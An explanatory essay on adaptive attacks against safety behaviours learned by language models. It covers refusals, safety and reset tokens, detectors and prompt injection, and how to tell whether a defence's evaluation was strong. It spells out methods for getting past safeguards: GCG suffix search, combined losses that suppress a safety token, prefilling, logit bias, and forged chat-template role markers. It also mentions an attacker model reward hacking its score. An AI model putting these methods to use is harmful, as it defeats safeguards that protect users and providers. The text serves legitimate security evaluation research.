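# Adaptive attacks on the safety behaviours that language models learn

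## Safety behaviours that a model learns, and what an attacker can reach

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Such models can answer questions and write software, and they can send email or make payments once developers connect them to other programs. Some of what they can produce is dangerous, such as working instructions for a weapon, so developers train them to withhold it. A model may learn to refuse, to emit a special symbol that makes the surrounding software stop or discard the answer, or to produce incoherent text when its internal state resembles the state that accompanies harmful output. These are learned interventions, which are safety behaviours that come from training and should activate when a request or a response is harmful.

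Attackers search for inputs that stop a model's safety behaviours from triggering. A static attack is a fixed set of such inputs, written without regard to the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the input against it. How far a reported result can be trusted depends on which kind of attack was used. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero.

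### How a model produces an answer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (such as a common word, part of a rare one, or a punctuation mark) and replaces each with a number. From the sequence so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token *i* has logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability of coming next is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation, so each choice depends on the ones before it.

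Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and raising a setting called the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. When answers are sampled, a model that refuses a request with 90% probability will eventually comply if someone keeps asking. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave conventional safety training to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, or adjustable numbers. Under greedy decoding, it answered 5.2% of undisguised harmful prompts unsafely. With one sampled answer per prompt at temperature 1, the rate rose to 14.4%. With ten sampled answers per prompt, at least one was unsafe for 66% of the prompts.

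A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some properties of a text, including refusal, correspond to movement along a single direction in that space.

In pre-training, developers adjust a model's weights until it predicts ordinary text well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as example answers written by people. Reinforcement learning often follows, making preferred answers more probable. Most safety behaviour comes from these later stages. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can target these stages to recover harmful capabilities that the safety behaviour suppresses.

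### Judgement, signal, enforcement

A learned intervention has three parts. The first is a judgement, made within the model's computation, that the request or the answer so far is harmful. The second is a signal triggered by that judgement, which can be words of refusal, a special token, or a change in the activations. The third is enforcement, which keeps the harmful text from the user. When the signal is an apology, the model also handles enforcement, because text that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but a special token has no effect unless the serving software acts on it.

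Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and trains it never to reveal the murderer. When an answer would give away the ending, the model should emit a special SPOILER token, and the publisher's software then replaces the answer with a polite notice. One reader asks which character will miss the sequel because they are in prison. The model's judgement fails because the training data contained no similar question, so its activations don't register a spoiler and it answers. Another reader asks directly who the murderer is but insists on a one-word reply. The activations do register a spoiler, but the model gives the murderer's name a slightly higher probability than SPOILER, so it outputs the name and never emits the signal. A third reader has downloaded the model and runs it at home. The judgement and the signal both work, and the model emits SPOILER followed by the name,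 but the reader still sees the name because the publisher's software isn't there to replace the answer.

There is some evidence that judgement and signal can also occur separately in real models. *HARC* (2026) compares the direction in activation space that tracks harmfulness with the one that tracks refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B the two diverge most in the late layers. Where they are nearly at right angles, an input can activate one without the other, and *HARC* hypothesises that certain successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present. On enforcement, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to flag harmful text with a special token. The flag does not make the text any less usable, and they state that the method does not apply when the attacker holds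 the weights.

An attack can succeed if any one of the three parts fails. The defender also has to limit false alarms, since a chatbot that emits SPOILER in reply to everything is safe but useless.

The publisher could instead have left the chatbot unchanged and bought a filter, a separate model that classifies the input or the output as safe or unsafe. A filter has its own weights, so an input that fools the chatbot may not fool the filter, though Nasr and colleagues found inputs that fooled both. The argument for building the detector into the chatbot is that it can then use everything the chatbot has learned. If the chatbot can process Zulu, it may also be able to detect spoilers in Zulu, which a small filter may not. Xhonneux and colleagues add that their token, unlike a filter's verdict, becomes part of the text the model continues from.

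A fixed rule in software involves no learned judgement. Anthropic added one to an agent service in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the service's web-fetching tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result. Clever phrasing cannot create an exception to such a rule. But a rule covers only what its author can state exactly, and nobody has stated exactly what makes a text harmful.

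### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get something the developer wants the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly. It calls the third-party kind "indirect" and uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer.

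Prompt injection is possible because instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of tokens. Developers separate messages with a chat template, which places special tokens around each one and labels it as coming from the user, the model or a tool. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues observe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that a model could reliably identify every speaker by looking back to the last special token. But models also rely on style and superficial formatting, which an outsider can imitate.

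Jailbreaks and injected instructions require different things of a learned intervention. A jailbreak is usually meant to elicit content that would be harmful in anyone's hands. An injected instruction, such as one to forward an email or cancel a meeting, may be harmful only because the wrong person gave it. In that case, a model that has learned to recognise harmful content will not detect the attack.

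### What the attacker can reach

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, can read the activations and can compute gradients, which show how a small change anywhere in the input or the model would shift the output. Anyone has this access to a model whose developer has published the weights. At the second level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the output together with its probabilities. This attacker can tell that a change of wording helped if it lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 90%, even though the model refuses both times. At the third level, the attacker sees only the final text, which would be the same refusal in both cases. The second and third levels are both forms of black-box access, and services differ in what else they offer, such as control over the temperature.

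An attacker may also be able to prefill the model's answer, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue from them. Prefilling began as a convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. It is also an easy way past a refusal, since a model trained to write coherent text tends to carry on from an agreeable opening. When Zhang and colleagues prefilled such openings for their conventionally trained Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 85% of harmful prompts. Providers can withdraw the feature from models they host, but no one can withdraw it from a model that people run on their own machines. Anthropic dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and with Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, a request that prefills the answer or sets the temperature can return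 an error.

Fine-tuning access lets the attacker change the model instead of the input. Some providers let customers upload training examples and then use the fine-tuned model, so a customer may be able to train away the refusals without seeing the model's weights.

These levels combine in practice. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who holds a copy of the weights and wants harmful output from a commercial service that runs the same model. The attacker uses gradients on the copy to find an input, then sends that input to the service. Zhang and colleagues concede that a person with the weights could fine-tune the copy until it refuses nothing, and so has no need of the service. They want to learn how the intervention behaves in the worst case, which calls for a well-equipped attacker.

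### Why the attacker may know the design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should withstand an opponent who knows everything about it except the key. The key is the part kept secret because it is small and quick to change, whereas a design passes through many hands, eventually leaks and is hard to replace.

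Nasr and colleagues apply the assumption to language models and also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defence secure, in the sense that a cipher is secure, if a cluster of processors can break it within a day. They give MELON, a defence against prompt injection, as an example of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same tool calls. An automated search with no knowledge of MELON beat it 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B, and full knowledge of the design raised this to 95%.

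Hiding a design makes attacks harder, and a provider may reasonably keep the details quiet. But secrecy is a poor basis for an evaluation, because the result then depends on how long the secret lasts. Unlike ciphers, learned interventions have no key, so when a weakness becomes known, the provider has nothing small to change and may have to retrain the model. The provider can't rely on a proof of security either, since NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees. The provider therefore has to rely on testing by people who know how the intervention works.

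A provider can make a special token privileged, which means that users cannot type it or change its probability, even if they know that it exists and what it does. Interventions that rely on a special token need this protection because some services let customers add a number of their choosing, called a logit bias, to a token's logit. Subtracting 20 divides the token's odds by nearly half a billion, so a user could suppress the token without changing the model's judgement. When Zhang and colleagues did this to their own reset token, which makes the software discard everything written so far, the rate of unsafe answers doubled without any attack on the prompt.

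It is hard to keep users from typing the token. If someone types the characters that spell a special token, the tokenizer should break them into ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard setting for this covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. In 33 of 67 distinct configurations, which serve 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the Hugging Face platform, it misses tokens that mark tool output. On three of four model families, breaking forged role markers into ordinary tokens cut the success rate of prompt injections by 39 to 66 percentage points.

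It did not always eliminate the effect, and Edelman and colleagues fooled current commercial models with look-alike markers made of ordinary text. Both groups studied markers of who is speaking, not safety tokens. Software that checks for a token's number will not mistake a look-alike for the token, but the model might. Providers therefore have to test whether a token is privileged, which published evaluations of token-based safeguards mostly assume.

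### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the attack gets a harmful result past every safeguard. If the model writes something dangerous but the software discards it before the user sees it, the attack has failed.

With hundreds of answers to read, another model generally judges which ones are harmful. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to label answers in their safety evaluation. Xhonneux and colleagues counted the defence as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had refused, or if the probability of the flag token had passed a threshold. By that standard, a useless, rambling reply counts as a successful attack if the model neither refuses nor flags it. Tool-using agents are easier to score, since Zhan and colleagues could check whether the agent had called the tool that the attacker named.

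The baseline matters as much as the judge when interpreting an attack's success rate. In an office-work test by Edelman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed malicious instructions from a planted message 47.8% of the time and the same instructions from its real user 49.8% of the time. The message's imitation of the user had therefore worked almost perfectly, although the first figure alone would suggest a defence that held about half the time. Success rates from different papers are seldom comparable because they differ in their baselines, their judges and the number of attempts each attacker had. Judge models can also be fooled, sometimes by the same inputs that fooled the model under test, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

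## How an adaptive attack is built, and how to tell whether it was strong

Researchers first worked out how to build adaptive attacks on image classifiers, before there were chatbots to protect. An image classifier is a neural network that turns a picture's pixel values into a label, such as "truck" or "frog". In 2013 two research groups reported that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make the network return the wrong label. Pictures changed this way are called adversarial examples.

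To make an adversarial image, an attacker usually starts with a loss, a number that falls as the network gets closer to choosing the wrong label. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to lower the loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

### What happened to the image defences

Attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly mostly failed, so defenders tried to detect and reject the images instead. Such a detector does much the same job as a learned intervention. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know the detector existed. The second knew everything about it, including its weights. The third knew how the detector had been trained but did not have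 its weights, and practised on a copy trained for the purpose. All ten detectors failed. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

A detector can catch nearly all attacks made for an earlier model and still fail against attacks made for the detector itself. Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh label, "adversarial". Carlini and Wagner confirmed that the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of adversarial pictures made for the original one. But when they ran the same algorithm on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the new pictures needed only about 10% more distortion than the old ones.

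Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained that many other defences had looked strong because they masked gradients. A defence masks gradients when it leaves the attack without a useful gradient, even though inputs that would defeat it exist. A gradient-based attacker is like a blindfolded walker who searches for a valley by feeling the slope underfoot. If the hillside is cut into flat terraces, the walker feels no slope and stops before reaching the valley.

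Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part. When a defence cleaned up the picture with a step that has no usable gradient, they ran the step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. When a defence made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many draws. But a classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, without masking its gradients, still labelled 47% of the pictures correctly under attack.

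Some language model defences use software that discards an answer when a special token appears. This check is all or nothing, so it gives an attacker no gradient to follow. But the token's probability changes smoothly, so an attacker with the model's weights can follow that probability's gradient to make the token less likely.

By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless got past all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. They concluded that defenders had chosen and applied attacks poorly. Some had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence. Others had optimised a loss that did not closely match the attack's goal, so even a perfect search could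 have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, partly because a simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive evaluation of language-model defences is worse now than it was for image-model defences a decade ago. Many defenders test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a general-purpose search without adjusting it to the defence.

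### Two goals in one objective

To get past a learned intervention, an input has to produce the harmful behaviour and also keep the intervention from firing. Attackers usually combine both goals in a single number to minimise:

*L*(*x*) = −log *P*(target | *x*) + *λ* · *s*(*x*)

The input is *x*, and the target is text that the attacker wants the model to produce, often just the opening words of a compliant answer. The expression −log *P*(target | *x*) falls as that text becomes more probable. The score *s*(*x*) rises with the probability of the intervention. It might be the logit of a special token, the log-probability of a refusal, or the output of a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations. The weight *λ* sets how much avoiding the intervention matters relative to getting the target text. Zhang and colleagues used an objective of this kind against their own reset token.

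Sometimes working toward one of the two goals also helps with the other. For example, the chatbot should output SPOILER instead of revealing the murderer in a detective novel. If the murderer's name and SPOILER are alternatives for the same position in the answer, making the name more probable tends to make SPOILER less probable, because the probabilities at each position add up to one.

The goals conflict if the chatbot can also emit SPOILER after it has named the murderer, because SPOILER then becomes more probable the more plainly an answer gives away the ending. If *λ* is too small, the search finds a question that gets the name followed by SPOILER, and the software discards both. If *λ* is too large, the search ends up with a question about the weather, which neither triggers SPOILER nor reveals anything.

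Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, analysed this conflict in image detectors. The gradients for the two goals often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes part of the one before. The search can also waste its limited allowance of changes by pushing the detector's score far below the alarm threshold while the classifier still returns the right label. Adjusting *λ* may not help, because sometimes no single value suits both the start and the end of the search.

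Their remedy is to work on one goal at a time and remove from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose a picture has only two pixels. The best step for fooling the classifier is (1, 0), and the best step for fooling the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of these steps is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8, which is negative, so each step sets back the other goal. Subtracting from (1, 0) its component along (−0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48). This step makes 36% of the original progress against the classifier and, if it is small, hardly changes the detector's score.

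Bryniarski and colleagues defeated four detectors with this method. One detector's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the new attack reached 100% with the same limit on changes to the picture.

The scale of each loss term also matters. Carlini and Wagner point out that no fixed weight can balance a loss that varies by several orders of magnitude during a search, so they computed their losses from logits, which vary much less than probabilities. They also found that the most obvious loss often made a defence look far more robust than it was.

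### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

An attacker cannot change a token slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. Gradients still help because a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if those numbers moved a little. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this information to improve an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request.

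In each round, GCG computes the gradient at every position in the suffix. It estimates how much each possible token swap would lower the loss by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the new token's embedding and the old one's. It picks a batch of promising swaps, runs the model on each to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. The method is called "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time, and "greedy" because it always takes the best immediate improvement.

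The estimate saves a great deal of computation, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows two million single-token swaps, far too many to try in every round. But the estimate is rough, since a gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to an embedding and a swap replaces the embedding with a distant one, so GCG has to check the best candidates on the model itself. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original method runs for 500 rounds with 512 queries in each, so a single short suffix takes about 256,000 queries.

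GCG is not adaptive by itself, because its standard loss measures only how probable the target text is. Against the detective chatbot, it would search for a suffix that makes the murderer's name probable, without accounting for SPOILER. It becomes adaptive once the attacker adds a loss term for the intervention.

### Four ways to run the search

Nasr and colleagues describe GCG and many other attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended system, selects the most promising ones, and uses them to update the method for producing the next candidates. The loop can use gradients, reinforcement learning, search or human ingenuity.

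Gradient methods such as GCG need white-box access to the target model, or at least to a similar one. Their weakness is that they must use gradients over continuous embeddings to choose discrete tokens. Nasr and colleagues still find them unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Reinforcement learning can train a second language model to write attacks that score well. Nasr and colleagues gave this model the methods section of each defence's paper. In each session, it proposed an input, received the response and the score, and revised its proposal, for five rounds. They ran 32 sessions for each goal, and training then made the more successful tactics more likely. The method needs no gradients from the defended model, but it does need an informative score. In these tests, the score usually included the probability of the target text, which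 many services hide.

Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started if every early attempt fails, because there is no success to reward. Against Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection defence, the first attempts all scored low, and the attacking model improved only after it happened to find a few inputs that partly worked.

The attacking model can also learn to raise the score without achieving the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. In one test, the goal was to make the defended model output a particular phrase. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times in the input it wrote. This raised its score because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score did not show how well the defence worked.

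Search methods keep a pool of candidate attacks and try variations on the better ones. Nasr and colleagues had one language model write the variations and another grade the results from 1 to 10. Search works even if the attacker sees only the target model's final text. But the feedback has to be finer than success or failure, because otherwise near misses score the same as other failures and the search becomes random guessing. Searches can also get stuck on one idea. Most of the searches Nasr and colleagues ran stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

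Human attackers can use any information the system displays. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 participants could watch an AI agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios also given to the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once.

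Human attackers are expensive, though, and nobody can rerun a large contest for every new version of a model. Attackers also vary in skill. The average success rate per submission combines attempts by experts, beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly, so it can make a weak defence look strong.

### Signs of a weak attack

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a weak attack, and Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several such signs into automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). Both groups worked mainly with image classifiers, but much of their advice also applies to language models.

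One sign of a weak tailored attack is that a generic attack does better. Attackers who know more about the defence can always run the generic attack too, so if their best result is worse, the tailored search has gone wrong. If black-box attacks or random guesses succeed where a white-box attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

For example, Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, built a defence against prompt injection that rewrites untrusted text as plain facts and labels each source by how far the model should trust it. The system used an unmodified Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. Fairly simple attacks succeeded in 4 of 30 scenarios, while a more elaborate optimiser that could coordinate instructions across several sources succeeded in none.

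The optimiser could have copied a simpler attack and put harmless text in the other sources, so its failure may be due more to the search than to the defence. It had a budget of only ten per scenario. The difference could also be luck. If the two attacks were equally good, the optimiser would get none of the four successes about 6% of the time.

Another sign of a weak evaluation is that the defender reused attacks made for the undefended model. This tests only whether the defence stops those particular attacks, as with the retrained digit classifier. Pintor and colleagues suggest checking whether an input gets past the undefended model but not the defended one, which would mean the attacker optimised against the wrong model.

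In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested four older types of image detector, optimising each attack against both the classifier and the detector's score. Between 97% and 100% of the pictures that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

A strong attack also needs a large enough computing budget. If its success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the attack stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues mention two image defences that their developers had tested with only 7 and 10 gradient steps. They propose treating a search as unfinished if the loss fell by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps.

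If more computing does not make the attack more successful, the measured robustness may be accurate, but the search may also be stuck. New starting points or a different family of attack can help tell which. The cause can also be a bug. Pintor and colleagues found that the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last image in a search instead of the best one, and so discarded successful attacks.

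Readers can judge an attack's budget only if the evaluation reports it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the number of queries, the number of distinct prompts and interface details such as whether attackers can prefill answers or see token probabilities. The paper studies defences that stop competitors from training a model on another model's answers, but tests of learned interventions need the same information.

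An attack can also fail because the rules allow too small a change. Allowing larger changes should make it succeed more often. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit, the attack is broken, because the attacker could simply replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck.

Text has no exact equivalent, since there may be no input that gets a harmful answer past every safeguard. But an attacker can test part of the objective separately. For example, an unrestricted search for a prompt that a probe scores low has to succeed, because any harmless prompt gets a low score.

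The results also depend on how the limit on changes to a picture is measured. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a new detector on attacks designed to evade it. When no pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range, between 51% and 57% of successful adversarial pictures got past the detector. When they instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures to 3.0, about 95% got past it on two datasets, but only 38% on a third.

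Picture size may partly explain why the detector did worst on the first two datasets. Their pictures are 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows the attacker a much larger change. The third dataset's pictures are 96 by 96 at their original size, where the same change has a length of about 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is tighter.

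Tests that use only greedy decoding can miss successful attacks. If an attack lowers the probability of a refusal to 90%, greedy decoding still returns the refusal every time. But if the service samples its answers, someone who asks ten times has a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65% chance of getting at least one answer that is not a refusal.

Finally, the judge may be wrong. The risk is greatest when the attacker optimises against the same judge that later scores the attack, because inputs that exploit the judge's mistakes then count as successes. Nasr and colleagues found errors even in an automatic check of whether an agent had carried out a planted task, and asked people to settle the disputed cases.

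Judges can also count failed attacks as successes. Shkolnikov graded the same defence in three ways. A text search for the word the attacker wanted gave a defended rate of 85%, while a language model that checked whether the answer carried out the planted instruction gave 94%. The text search gave a lower rate because it counted answers that quoted the word but declined to obey as successful attacks. A third, more lenient method gave 98%, but it also gave the undefended model 97.6%, so it could barely measure the defence's effect.

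A defence that passes all these checks may still fail against a better attack. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### No successes in thirty attempts

In Shkolnikov's test, the elaborate optimiser failed in all 30 scenarios. That might suggest a success rate of zero, but 30 scenarios are too few to show it. If the true success rate is *p* and the scenarios are independent, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. This probability equals 5% when

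*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095.

The result therefore rules out only success rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence (one-sided). An attack with that success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one of ten targets. The attack would have to fail in all of 299 scenarios to bring the upper limit below 1%.

Even then, the 9.5% limit would apply only to this attack, with this budget, on scenarios like these. Other attacks could succeed more often. The simpler attacks on the same defence succeeded in 4 of 30 scenarios, or 13%.

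### A score that barely moved

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, October 2026) tested a small detector that scores a prompt from its embeddings and flags it if the score is above zero. The embeddings came from Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million weights and no safety training. A white-box attack changed the embeddings directly instead of swapping tokens, but could move them a total distance of at most 0.5 across the whole prompt. After 100 gradient steps on 20 harmful prompts, the mean score had fallen from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt had evaded the detector.

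Within this limit, the attack lowered the mean score by only 0.006, and the score would have had to fall about 600 times as far to reach zero. This does not show that the detector is robust to attacks in general. Thapliyal attributes the attack's failure mainly to the limit, which was small compared with the detector's margin. That explanation is plausible, but a search with a useless gradient could have produced the same numbers.

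Two tests can tell these explanations apart. For small movements, the score can change by at most roughly the length of the gradient times the distance allowed, here 0.5. If that product is close to 0.006, the attack did about as well as the limit permitted, but if it is much larger, the search failed. TheIIsecond test is to raise the limit step by step. Harmless prompts score about −1.5 on average, so a working attack has to succeed once it can move the embeddings far enough to match those of a harmless prompt.

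Thapliyal also tried attacks that swap whole tokens, running ten steps on each of 30 harmful prompts. Although the detector had withstood tiny changes to the embeddings, an attacker with gradients evaded it on all 30 prompts, and an attacker who saw only its score evaded it on 28. Neither attack succeeded when a jailbreak template surrounded the request. Thapliyal suggests that the longer text spreads the signs of harm over more tokens, in which case ten swaps may have been too few.

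A real attacker wants to evade the detector and still get a harmful answer from the language model. The token-swapping attacks aimed only to lower the detector's score, and they counted as successful once it fell below zero, whether or not a model would still have given a harmful answer to the altered prompt.

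## A token that discards unsafe text

A language model cannot delete a token it has written, and once it has begun a harmful answer it tends to continue. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, to emit a reset token when an answer turns unsafe and then write a new answer. The serving software deletes the first answer and the reset token, so the user sees only the new answer. Zhang and colleagues call this backtracking. They also published an attack tailored to it, which few developers of learned interventions have done for their own methods.

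They reasoned that a model may find it easier to recognise harm in a half-written answer than to foresee it from the request. Safety training cannot cover every way of disguising a request. Other researchers, for example, had got past GPT-4's refusals by writing in Zulu or in base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of ordinary characters. But a harmful answer often looks much the same however the user worded the request.

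An earlier paper, *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023), trained a model to use a backspace token that removes the token before it. When Cundy and Ermon added a random token to the end of a passage, the model deleted it immediately in all their printed examples except one, where the token happened to make sense in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues' token deletes the whole answer, normally just once, which let them use standard training methods. The model can still read the deleted text while it writes the replacement.

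### Teaching a model to reset

Each training example contains a request *x*, a safe answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer off at random points until the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled what remained as unsafe. If *u* is this unsafe beginning, supervised training minimises the average of

*L* = −log *P*(reset, *y*<sup>+</sup> | *x*, *u*) − log *P*(*y*<sup>+</sup> | *x*)

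The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to follow an unsafe beginning with a reset and a safe answer. The second term falls as the model becomes more likely to give the safe answer straight away. Neither term rewards the model for producing *u*, so the training does not directly make unsafe beginnings more likely.

This stage achieved little by itself. Llama reset on only 0.2% of 1,033 harmful prompts and answered 4.8% unsafely, compared with 5.3% for a version trained on the same data without resets. But when Zhang and colleagues prefilled the answer with an agreeable opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time. One possible reason is that the unsafe beginnings in the training data came from other models' answers, so the model may have learned to break off text it was given, such as a prefilled opening, but not text it wrote itself.

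The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In some pairs, the preferred answer starts unsafely, resets and ends safely, while the rejected answer continues unsafely to the end. In others, the preferred answer is safe throughout, while the rejected answer starts safely, resets and then turns unsafe. The two answers in a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the comparison, and the training signal comes from what follows, either a reset or more of the same answer.

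After DPO, Llama reset on 49.9% of the harmful prompts and Gemma on 60.6%. Some of these resets were unnecessary. In one published example, Llama refuses a request, resets, and refuses again in different words. The choice of preference pairs may have encouraged this, because the rejected answers include resets that lead to something unsafe but none that are pointless. Zhang and colleagues mention a kind of pair that would discourage pointless resets, but did not try it. The models hardly ever reset on ordinary requests.

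### Fewer unsafe answers, even after ten tries

After both stages of training, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time under greedy decoding, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. Gemma's rate was 6.1%, compared with 10.8% without resets. The paper's abstract describes Llama's improvement as a fall from 6.1% to 1.5%, but 6.1% is Gemma's rate with resets. The version published at a conference in 2025 repeats the error. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness scored out of 10, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

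The gap widens when the service samples its answers. With one sample at temperature 1, Llama answered 2.8% of the prompts unsafely with backtracking and 14.4% without it. With ten samples per prompt, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts with backtracking and 66% without it. For Gemma, the ten-sample figures were 39% and more than 80%. Even when Zhang and colleagues drew two answers from the ordinary models and kept the safer one, the results were less safe than a single answer from the backtracking models.

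Ten samples from backtracking Llama produced at least one unsafe answer 16% of the time. If every prompt had carried the same 2.8% risk per sample, the figure would have been about 25%. It is lower because failures cluster on certain prompts. Someone who keeps asking will therefore fail with many requests but get unsafe answers to others fairly quickly. Zhang and colleagues consider these rates far from what users would expect of a safe model.

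Resets also slow the system down. On the harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's logit removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same. Subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers to about 3%, which is still below the 5.2% of the model trained without resets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training on safe answers and not from the token.

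### An objective aimed at the reset token

Zhang and colleagues then attacked their own models. They assumed that the attacker has a copy of the weights but must get the harmful answer from a service where the reset token is privileged. They also assumed that whatever follows a reset is safe, since a provider could replace it with a fixed refusal. The attacker therefore has to prevent a reset at every token of the answer.

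Their objective for a request *p*, an adversarial suffix *a* and a target text *t* is

*L*(*a*) = −log *P*(*t* | *p*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(0, 5 + log *P*(reset | *p*, *a*, *t*<sub><*i*</sub>))

where *t*<sub><*i*</sub> is the part of the target before position *i*. The first term rewards suffixes that make the target more likely. The sum adds a penalty for each position at which the model might reset. If the probability of a reset at some position is 50%, the penalty there is 5 + log 0.5, or about 4.3. At 5% it is about 2.0. Once the probability falls below *e*<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.67%, the penalty is zero, and the search can concentrate on the target.

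The penalty covers only the positions inside the target. Suppose the detective chatbot has a reset token, and the attacker's target is an opening that promises to name the murderer. The search may find a suffix that gets the chatbot through this opening without a reset, but the chatbot may then reset as soon as it writes the name.

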